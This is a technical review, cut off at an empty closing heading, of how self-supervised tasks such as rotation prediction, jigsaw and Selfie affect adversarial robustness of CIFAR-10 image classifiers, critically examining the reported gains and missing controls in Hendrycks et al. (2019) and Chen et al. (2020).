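# Self-supervised auxiliary tasks as regularizers for adversarial robustness

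## Adversarial training and self-supervised tasks

A self-supervised task trains a neural network using correct answers that come from the data itself rather than from human labels. For instance, a program rotates a photograph by 90 degrees, and the network has to name the angle. Computer vision researchers first used such tasks to learn from unlabelled images. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) added rotation prediction to the training of an image classifier on fully labelled data. They reported that the classifier became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input. Other groups then tried different tasks and different ways of combining them with adversarial training, the standard defence against such changes.

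### Adversarial examples and how to train against them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change could make a deep network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed a classifier's answer changing from "panda" to "gibbon" when each pixel value moved by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record.

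The limit on the change is called epsilon (ε). Most work on this topic measures the change in the ℓ∞ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual setting is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a limit, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call it highly restrictive as a model of real threats. They defend it as a well-defined test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

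Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough. A linear unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the sum grows by about $96m$, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range.

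Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ the classification loss. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack has just produced.

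The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and a step size α of 2, the allowed range is 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 107. If the gradient of the loss at this pixel is positive, raising the value raises the loss, so the step moves it to 109 and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ cuts it back to 108. If the gradient is negative, the value drops to 105 and the projection leaves it unchanged. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the resulting image.

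Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven such steps per image, which adds seven gradient computations to every update of the weights. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of full size ε and needs much less computation, but training with it failed at large ε because the network overfitted to those particular perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, since the loss has many local peaks. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better on these networks.

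Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images under a named attack at a named epsilon, such as 20-step PGD at 8/255, or AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Carlini and colleagues point out that the true worst case usually can't be computed, so robust accuracy is measured against one attack and the real figure may be lower. For example, with the same weights and epsilon, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

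The adversarially trained model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Increasing robustness lowers accuracy on normal images, so researchers who report a gain in one need to report the change in the other.

### Rotation, jigsaw and contrastive tasks

Many self-supervised tasks follow one recipe: transform the image, then ask the network which transformation it was. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes this as

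$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,v}\left[-\log p_\phi\left(v \mid f_\theta(v(x))\right)\right]$$

where $v$ is a transformation drawn from a finite set, $f_\theta$ the network that turns an image into features, and $p_\phi$ a small output layer, or head, that guesses $v$ from those features.

In rotation prediction, a program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. A photograph of a dog turned upside down is labeled "180", and the program assigns this label without human annotation. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, argued that a network can hardly solve this task without locating the object, recognizing roughly what it is, and learning its usual orientation. Their trained network did focus on heads, eyes and tails. A program can rotate an image by right angles just by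 flipping and transposing the pixel grid. Rescaling would leave faint resampling traces, which a network could use to predict the label without recognizing the object. Rotation prediction fails on pictures of round objects, which look much the same at every angle.

The features were useful for ordinary classification. Gidaris and colleagues trained the first two blocks of a network on rotation alone, froze them, and trained only the last block on CIFAR-10 labels. The network reached 91.16% accuracy, compared with 92.80% when every block was trained on labels and 72.50% when the first two blocks were left at random values. *V-GIFT* (2026) uses the same task, with the same four angles, to train models that take both images and text.

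Jigsaw prediction scrambles an image instead of rotating it. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) cut a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and reordered the nine tiles by a permutation such as (3, 1, 2, 9, 5, 4, 8, 7, 6). Nine tiles allow 362,880 orders. They picked 1,000 of these and trained the network to classify which one had been used. The network can place a tile showing an ear by learning roughly where ears sit on a head, but it can also do so by matching edges and colours across the cuts. Noroozi and Favaro called such solutions shortcuts, and left random gaps between the tiles (11 pixels on average) to block them.

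Contrastive learning drops the idea of naming a transformation. The program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image, and training pulls the features of the two views together while pushing the views of all other images away. In SimCLR, the version of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the alterations are random cropping, colour distortion and blur. A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ views. For a pair $i, j$ from the same image the loss is

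$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is the feature vector of a view, sim the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The sum runs over the partner view and the $2(N-1)$ views of other images. With two images there are four views. Suppose τ = 0.5 and view $i$ has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each of the two others. The fraction is then about 0.71 and the loss 0.34. If the partner also had similarity 0.1, the fraction would be one third and the loss 1.10.

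Shortcuts exist here too. Two crops of the same photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone can tell images apart, which is why the colour distortion matters so much.

Predicting rotations requires a network to encode the transformation, whereas contrastive training makes its representations invariant to the transformation. Adversarial robustness also requires invariance, in this case to the perturbation, so contrastive learning seems more closely related to it. Rotation prediction nevertheless came first in this line of work.

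### Auxiliary loss or pretraining

A self-supervised task can enter the training of a robust classifier in two ways. As an auxiliary loss, it runs at the same time as the supervised training. The classifier and the self-supervised head share all the layers up to the last ones, and training minimizes a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{class}}(x', y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{self}}(\tilde{x})$$

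Here $x'$ is the adversarial version of the image and $\tilde{x}$ is the input to the self-supervised task, which may be clean or adversarial depending on the method. Only the first term uses the label $y$. With λ = 0 the formula reduces to plain adversarial training. As λ grows, the second task uses more of the shared layers' capacity, leaving less for classification. There may be little to spare, because Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training already needs larger networks than ordinary training. At test time the classifier does not need the extra head.

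In pretraining, the network first learns only the self-supervised task, such as predicting rotations or solving jigsaws. The self-supervised head is then removed, and the network is fine-tuned on the labels, starting from the pretrained weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, preferred this order and objected that training on both losses together scales badly and loses the benefit of a pretrained starting point. Pretraining can also use unlabeled images, and one pretrained network can be the starting point for many classifiers. Its weakness is that nothing in fine-tuning preserves the pretrained features, whereas an auxiliary loss continues to shape the features until training ends.

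In general, a regularizer is an addition to training that keeps a model from fitting its training set too closely. Weight decay, for example, adds a penalty on large weights. An auxiliary loss constrains the features instead. Many sets of weights fit the labelled images, and the auxiliary loss steers training toward those whose features can also be used to predict the rotation angle or the tile order, without adding any labelled data. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term in this sense when they write that self-supervision alongside full supervision "provides strong regularization". Pretraining adds no term to the classification loss and works only through the starting weights, so it is a regularizer only in a looser sense.

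Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that generic regularization methods, including dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and pretraining, did not significantly reduce a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples. The 2019 proposal was narrower, since it kept adversarial training and added the self-supervised task to it.

### Why the idea looked attractive in 2019

Adversarial training had a data problem. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 that fitted its training set completely, even under attack. On test images its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower, while its clean accuracy was around 87%. The network had learned to resist attacks on the images it had seen, and much of that resistance did not carry over to new ones. (Later work found that the gap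 can widen late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting.)

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that the problem is unavoidable in one simple setting. Their model has two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so each coordinate has a signal of about 1, with noise of order $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error. A classifier that withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of constant size ε requires on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, every learning algorithm does little better than chance under attack.

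A rough calculation shows where that number comes from. Averaging $n$ labelled examples gives weights equal to $\theta^*$ plus noise of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ per coordinate. The score of a typical image is about $d$. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. As long as noise dominates the weights, this reduction is about $\epsilon d^{5/4}/\sqrt{n}$, which is less than $d$ once $n$ exceeds $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

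It is unclear how far this carries over to photographs. In a second model with binary features, Schmidt and colleagues found that a simple thresholding step removes the need for extra data, so this need depends on the data distribution. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) later proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in some simple models, additional data widens the gap in clean error between robust and standard classifiers.

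In the spring of 2019, several groups showed that much of the missing data could be unlabelled. This is possible because robustness largely requires stability, meaning that the prediction stays the same within ε of an image, whatever the right answer is. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the expected robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which does not. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier, used it to predict labels for unlabelled images, and then ran adversarial training on all the images. They proved that in the Gaussian model this method achieves robustness with no more labels than ordinary learning needs. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, adding 531,000 unlabelled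 images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring their true labels added at most one more. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found that on CIFAR-10 unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement expected from the same number of labelled ones.

Those results all relied on more images. A self-supervised task on the existing training set adds none, but researchers hoped it would extract more signal from that set, because each photograph supplies four rotated copies whose rotations are known, in addition to its class label. The Gaussian theorem does not support this hope, because its lower bound holds for every algorithm that sees the same $n$ examples, including one with an auxiliary task. Any benefit on real photographs has to come from something the task's designer knows about photographs that the class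 labels don't convey, such as that people mostly take them the right way up. But the experiment was easy to run, since it needed only an extra output layer and some additional computation.

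## Rotation prediction added to adversarial training

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the idea in about its simplest form. They took adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues had set it up, gave the network a second output that predicts rotations, and compared it with the same network without that output. The images came from CIFAR-10 and epsilon was 8/255. (The paper's other experiments, on outliers, corrupted images and wrong labels, used ordinary training.)

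### The loss and the training attack

The network was a Wide ResNet 40-2, which is 40 layers deep and twice as wide as the basic design. That is small for adversarial training. The class head and the four-way rotation head both take their input from the layer before the last. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{class}}(x', y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{rot}}(x'), \qquad L_{\text{rot}}(x') = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} -\log p_{\text{rot}}\left(r \mid R_r(x')\right)$$

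with λ = 0.5. Here $x'$ is again the adversarial image, $R_r$ turns an image by the angle $r$, and $p_{\text{rot}}$ is the output of the rotation head. The attack perturbs the upright photograph first, and the program then makes four turned copies of the perturbed photograph. Only the upright copy enters the class term, so the classifier never has to recognize an upside-down dog.

Suppose the rotation head gives the correct angle a probability of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 on the four copies. The losses are 0.11, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.22, and their average of 0.34, weighted by 0.5, adds 0.17 to the total loss. A head that gives equal probability to all four angles would add 0.69. A classifier that gives equal probability to ten classes has a class loss of 2.30, so the class term is much larger than the rotation term early in training.

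Hendrycks and colleagues trained against a ten-step PGD attack that maximizes the sum $L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{rot}}$ instead of the class loss alone, with equal weights rather than the 0.5 used for training. The attack searches for a single change to the pixels that makes the class hard to predict and also makes the rotation angle hard to predict in all four positions. As written, this requires passing the rotated copies through the network at every attack step, which takes several times as much computation as the ordinary attack. At test time the attack maximizes only the class loss, because the evaluation measures whether the classifier can be fooled.

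### Accuracy under attack

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 84.2 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Adversarial, with rotation prediction | 83.5 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adding rotation prediction to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7. Clean accuracy fell by 11.3 points overall, from 94.8% to 83.5%, and adversarial training itself accounts for 10.6 of those points. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected to the overall fall.

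The test attack with fewer steps uses a step size of 2/255, and the one with more steps uses 0.3/255. Both can cross the full range of allowed perturbations, which is 16/255 wide. Accuracy was the same to one decimal place under both attacks, so running PGD for longer would probably not have found more adversarial examples, though a different kind of attack might have.

Hendrycks and colleagues also attacked the trained networks at epsilons from 4/255 to 10/255. The advantage of the network with rotation prediction grew with epsilon, and at the same accuracy it withstood perturbations up to 11% larger than the network with plain adversarial training did. At the usual setting, 11% is a little less than one step on the 0–255 scale. They reasonably conclude that clean accuracy alone hides the benefit. However, I would expect roughly the same pattern, with accuracy starting slightly lower and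 falling more slowly, from plain adversarial training at a larger epsilon, and the paper has no such run for comparison.

PGD can also fail for a bad reason. Some defences leave the network just as vulnerable but make its gradients useless, so that an attack that follows gradients gets lost. To check for this, Hendrycks and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which needs no gradients. It draws a random vector $v$ of +1s and −1s, evaluates the loss a small distance $c$ to either side of the image, and estimates the gradient as

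$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x + cv) - L(x - cv)}{2c}\, v$$

averaged over many draws. They noticed no degradation relative to standard PGD training, but gave no figures. This makes useless gradients a less likely explanation for the 5.6 points. It is weak evidence about anything else, because on a network with sound gradients SPSA is a noisy substitute for PGD and usually the weaker attack.

The method changes both the training loss and the training attack, and a second reviewer asked which change produced the gain. An appendix to the paper reports, again without figures, that results were similar when the attack targeted only the class head. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the rotation loss is the crucial component. However, Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon later found, in *When does visual self-supervision aid adversarial training in improving adversarial robustness?*, that attacking both losses matters.

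### The gain on top of TRADES

Plain PGD training was no longer the strongest baseline in 2019. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image. The penalty is based on the difference between the network's predictions for that image and for its worst perturbation within epsilon. It pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, and its weight sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

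Hendrycks and colleagues also added rotation prediction to TRADES. Their best combined model scored 1.22 points above TRADES alone and 7.79 points above plain PGD training. They did not report the accuracies themselves, but if the PGD baseline is the same 44.8%, the combined model reached about 52.6% and TRADES alone about 51.4%. TRADES alone would then be about a point more accurate than PGD training with rotation prediction, which reached 50.4%.

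If the two improvements had simply added up, the combination would have reached about 57%. Instead, rotation prediction kept only about a fifth of the gain it had shown on the weaker baseline. A decomposition from Zhang and colleagues suggests why:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Robust error is the natural error (images the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation) plus the boundary error (images it gets right, but which lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to change the prediction). Under PGD, plain adversarial training has a robust error of 55.2% (15.8% natural and 39.4% boundary). Adding rotation prediction lowers the total to 49.6% (16.5% natural and 33.1% boundary). The whole gain is in the boundary error, which TRADES penalizes directly. It seems likely that rotation prediction and TRADES had partly overlapping effects,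 and that some of the 5.6-point gain reflects a weak baseline.

Other readings are possible. Gains from any source tend to shrink as a baseline improves, and Hendrycks and colleagues may not have found the best weight for the rotation loss alongside TRADES. The 1.22-point gain may also be an overestimate, since it belongs to their "best-performing" combination and the paper does not say how many they tried. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point from the sampling of test images alone. The 5.6-point gain is far larger than that error, but the 1.22-point gain is only a little over twice as large.

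### Shape, texture and the zebra

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly explain, in the caption to a picture of a zebra, why learning to predict an image's rotation might help a network resist tiny changes to its pixels. Stripes may be enough to classify the animal, but they don't show whether it is upside down. Predicting rotation therefore requires the network to model shape, which "may improve robustness".

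One reviewer of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether any self-supervised task would do and what was special about rotations. Another remained unconvinced after the rebuttal and wanted to see results for tasks other than rotation. The area chair named the lack of theoretical justification as the reviewers' main concern but recommended accepting the paper for its empirical results.

Texture is also more informative about rotation than the caption suggests. The stripes on a zebra's flank run roughly up and down, so after a quarter turn they run sideways. A network could use the stripes alone to separate 0 and 180 degrees from 90 and 270, which would halve the rotation loss from 1.39 to 0.69. Only telling upright from upside down requires another cue, and a strip of sky along one edge would often be enough.

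The shape-based explanation requires that rotation prediction make an adversarially trained classifier rely more on shape, and that this reliance make it harder to fool. Shape bias is usually measured on cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. It is the percentage of "cat" answers among all answers that are either "cat" or "elephant". A direct test, which nobody appears to have published, would compare the shape bias of two adversarially trained networks that differ only in the rotation loss. It would then raise shape bias another way, such as by training on images with altered textures, and check whether robust accuracy also rises.

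The closest experiment did not use adversarial training. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on ImageNet using rotation prediction alone, then froze the convolutional layers and trained the remaining layers on class labels. Shape bias was 32.3% for a ResNet-50, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels throughout. For AlexNet, it was 47.0% compared with 29.8%. Rotating the training images without predicting the angle made no difference (19.4% against 19.5%), so the effect comes from the prediction task.

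The ResNet-50 hardly improved at recognizing shape, so this result is weaker support for the zebra story than it appears. The network chose the correct shape on 14.2% of the cue-conflict images, up from 13.5%, while correct texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. Shape bias is a ratio, and it rose mainly because the network got worse at texture. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 44.4% compared with 75.8%. Hermann and colleagues suggest that textures which look the same at every angle don't help predict rotation, so training on that task doesn't encourage the network to preserve them. Rotation prediction might have a different effect as an auxiliary loss, because the network would still be learning from class labels, which encourages it to keep useful textures.

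Self-supervision does not generally remove the preference for texture. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* reports a strong texture bias in most of the self-supervised networks tested and a weaker one in SimCLR, where around 60% of decisions followed texture. Hermann and colleagues found that a supervised network trained with SimCLR's image augmentations had a higher shape bias than SimCLR (40.4% against 37.0%), which suggests that SimCLR's weaker texture bias comes from the augmentations rather than the self-supervised task.

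Human observers recognize objects mostly by shape, and *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) finds no comparable reliance on shape in either supervised or self-supervised networks.

A bigger difficulty for the explanation is that adversarial training alone seems to make networks rely more on shape. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared three standard network designs with adversarially trained versions of them. The standard networks chose shape over texture about 25% of the time and the adversarially trained ones about 67%. They also tested photographs cut into shuffled patches, which destroys shape but keeps much of the texture. A standard ResNet-50 classified 58.0% of these correctly and the adversarially trained one only 34.5%, though both had classified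 the intact photographs correctly. So the baseline that Hendrycks and colleagues improved on may already have relied mostly on shape, with no rotation task. The comparison is indirect, since Chen and colleagues used larger images and limited the perturbation by its overall length (the ℓ2 norm) rather than per pixel.

Their results also raise the possibility that a preference for shape is a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. In AlexNet and GoogLeNet, adversarial training made the filters much smoother, and in AlexNet the smoother first-layer filters blocked pixel-level noise. Such filters would also remove fine texture. If the preference for shape is only a by-product, pushing a network further toward shape by some other means would not necessarily make it more robust.

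Experiments on image corruptions such as noise and blur give some reason to doubt that a higher shape bias would improve robustness. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports that networks pretrained on edge maps had a higher shape bias but no consistent gain in robustness. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on images with changed styles and worse on noisy ones. Neither result concerns adversarial examples, for which the effect could differ.

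*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes even the premise that ordinary classifiers prefer texture. It criticizes the cue-conflict test for forcing a choice between two cues. Its experiments instead suppress one kind of feature at a time and measure how much accuracy falls, and they show a pronounced reliance on local shape. If classifiers do rely on local shape, rotation prediction could still help by drawing attention to the layout of the whole object. That explanation differs from the one in the caption and is also untested.

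### Missing controls

All the adversarial results come from one dataset and one architecture. The paper includes CIFAR-100 and ImageNet experiments, but they don't test adversarial robustness. The results may not carry over to smaller networks, which have less capacity to share between two tasks, or to other kinds of images, where rotation may be easier or harder to predict. Aerial photographs, for instance, often have no clear upright orientation, unlike digits.

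Hendrycks and colleagues report each adversarial accuracy as a single number, with no repeated runs or measure of spread. Running the same training code with different random seeds produces somewhat different networks, and without repeats we can't tell how different. A gain of 5.6 points would be surprisingly large for seed variation alone, but repeated runs are essential for judging the 1.22-point gain on TRADES.

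The comparison also lacks a control for the rotated images themselves. In the corruption experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on rotated images without the angle-prediction task, and its accuracy fell. They report no such run with adversarial training, no baseline given the same extra computation, and no results for values of λ other than 0.5.

Finally, they do not describe an early-stopping control. Because of robust overfitting, a network may be less robust at the end of training than it was earlier. If plain adversarial training had passed its peak by the end of the run and the rotation loss only delayed the decline, comparing the final networks would overstate the benefit. A simple check would be to save both networks throughout training, choose the best version of each on held-out images, and compare those two on the test set.

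## Pretraining on several self-supervised tasks before adversarial fine-tuning

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the classifier and the rotation head together. A year later, in *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Chen and colleagues tested pretraining instead, with and without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on the best single task raised robust accuracy from 47.22% to 51.05%, and averaging the predictions of three networks raised it to 54.64%. Much of the second gain may come from the averaging itself, regardless of which tasks the networks were pretrained on.

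### Selfie, rotation and jigsaw

The three pretraining tasks were rotation prediction, jigsaw and a newer task called Selfie. The jigsaw task in the code that Chen and colleagues published had 31 possible answers, compared with 1,000 in Noroozi and Favaro's version.

*Selfie* (Trinh, Luong and Le, 2019) adapts an idea from language models, which can learn by filling in words deleted from a sentence. The network only has to pick the missing piece of an image from a list, not predict its exact pixels. Exact pixels are a poor target because shifting an edge slightly changes many of them.

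A 32 × 32 image splits into 16 patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Suppose the program hides four of them. The first three blocks of a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, turn every patch into a feature vector. A small Transformer then combines the 12 visible patches into one summary vector. To ask about a particular gap, the program adds a learned vector for that position, which gives a query $v$, and compares it with the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_4$ of the hidden patches:

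$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(v \cdot h_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \exp(v \cdot h_j)}$$

If the product is 2.0 for the right patch and 0.5, 0 and 0 for the others, the right patch gets a probability of 0.67 and the loss is 0.40. A uniform guess would give a loss of 1.39. The wrong candidates are hard to rule out because they come from the same photograph. Late in training, most remaining mistakes are between patches with similar content, such as two pieces of sky.

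For classification, Trinh and colleagues kept the three pretrained blocks, added a fourth with random weights, and trained the whole network on full images. Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With 5% of the ImageNet labels, it raised accuracy from 35.6% to 46.7%. On CIFAR-10 with every label, it raised accuracy only from 95.5% to 95.7%, averaged over five runs.

Chen and colleagues' main experiments used the CIFAR-10 training set for both pretraining and fine-tuning, the setting where that gain was smallest, so a rise of nearly four points in robust accuracy is surprising. Adversarial training may benefit more from a better starting point because, as Schmidt and colleagues showed, it leaves a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than standard training does.

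### Eight combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning

In adversarial pretraining, the attack perturbs the image to raise the loss of the self-supervised task, without using class labels. For Selfie, it searches for small pixel changes that make the network put the wrong patch in the gap.

All the classifiers were ResNet-50s that took their first three blocks from pretraining. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while partial fine-tuning freezes the pretrained blocks and updates only the remaining layers. Either kind can use ordinary or adversarial training. The attacks were ten-step PGD in training and twenty-step PGD in testing, at the usual epsilon of 8/255.

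Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, ordinary | 94.24 / 0.00 | 94.24 / 0.00 | 94.24 / 0.00 |
| None | Full, adversarial | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 |
| Ordinary | Full, ordinary | 95.09 / 0.00 | 95.45 / 0.00 | 93.93 / 0.00 |
| Ordinary | Full, adversarial | 85.56 / 50.42 | 86.66 / 50.95 | 85.18 / 50.94 |
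| Adversarial | Partial, ordinary | 78.93 / 6.30 | 86.83 / 18.22 | 80.47 / 2.68 |
| Adversarial | Partial, adversarial | 74.30 / 37.65 | 82.32 / 45.10 | 72.76 / 32.59 |
| Adversarial | Full, ordinary | 94.69 / 0.00 | 94.79 / 0.00 | 93.06 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 86.02 / 51.05 | 85.66 / 50.40 | 84.50 / 49.61 |

The abstract reports gains of 3.83 points in robust accuracy and 1.3 in clean accuracy for adversarial Selfie pretraining over no pretraining. All six pretrained networks that went through full adversarial fine-tuning beat the baseline in robust accuracy, by 2.4 to 3.8 points. That consistency is better evidence than any single result, because each result appears to come from a single run.

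Chen and colleagues also report that pretraining roughly halves fine-tuning time. The baseline reached its reported result after 99 epochs (passes through the training set), and the pretrained networks reached theirs after 45 to 60. These counts exclude adversarial pretraining, which is computationally intensive with ten PGD steps, so the method saves computation overall only if several classifiers start from the same pretrained weights.

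The epoch counts also cast some doubt on the accuracy gain, because part of it could come from taking the pretrained networks from an earlier epoch. Every fine-tuning run lasted 100 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 30 and 50. Chen and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best clean accuracy, which does not guard against robust overfitting. A baseline taken from epoch 99 may be well past its most robust point, while the pretrained networks, taken from around the second cut, may be close to theirs.

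It isn't certain that this happened, because the caption of the paper's summary figure describes the same epoch counts as the time each network took to reach its best robust accuracy, which contradicts the stated selection rule. The results for networks picked by robust accuracy are in a supplement, whereas the headline gain comes from the main table.

### Ordinary pretraining does about as well

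The table gives little reason to prefer adversarial pretraining, the paper's main novelty, over ordinary pretraining when full adversarial fine-tuning follows. Averaged over the three tasks, ordinary pretraining gives 50.8% robust accuracy and 85.8% clean accuracy, while adversarial pretraining gives 50.4% and 85.4%. Adversarial pretraining does better for Selfie and worse for rotation and jigsaw. The speed-up doesn't depend on it either, since the ordinarily pretrained networks needed 45 to 60 epochs and the adversarially pretrained ones 46 to 50.

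Differences of about one percentage point between single runs are hard to interpret here. The adversarially pretrained jigsaw network has a robust accuracy of 49.61% in the main table and 48.83% in a later one, with no explanation. This gap is larger than the difference between ordinary and adversarial pretraining for Selfie or rotation.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing adversarial pretraining with randomized smoothing, a defence that trains the network to tolerate random noise added to images instead of a deliberate attack. After full adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 50.23% for Selfie, 51.25% for rotation and 50.94% for jigsaw. The jigsaw row has the same clean accuracy, robust accuracy and number of epochs as the one for ordinary pretraining, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The Selfie and rotation results fall in the same narrow range as before.

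The gain seems to come from starting with pretrained weights, and it hardly matters whether those weights are robust. The pretraining might not even need to be self-supervised. The obvious control would be to start adversarial training from the ordinary classifier with 94.24% clean accuracy, which learned from the same images, but the table doesn't include it. If that model also reached 50 or 51%, self-supervision would be just one way of getting a warm start.

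*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning from non-robust weights can perform poorly even at small epsilons, and can fail almost completely on difficult tasks or at large epsilons. The adversarial objective slows the network's adaptation to the new task early in training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, pretraining and fine-tuning used the same images, so the network had less to adapt to. Adversarial pretraining may help more when the data change between the two stages.

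Chen and colleagues also varied the number of pretraining images, drawing sets of 30,000, 50,000 and 150,000 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 also comes from. After adversarial pretraining and full adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 49.64%, 49.66% and 50.61%. Almost all of the growth is in the last step, although they describe it as steady, and the total gain of 0.97 points is only about twice the half-point standard error from sampling the test images. With the pretrained blocks frozen, robust accuracy barely changed (30.00%, 30.42% and 30.24%).

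The largest unlabelled set was only about three times the size of the labelled one. Trinh and colleagues found on ImageNet that Selfie's benefit increased sharply when there were at least ten times as many unlabelled images as labelled ones, so this experiment probably used too little unlabelled data to show how much it can help.

### How much robustness survives fine-tuning

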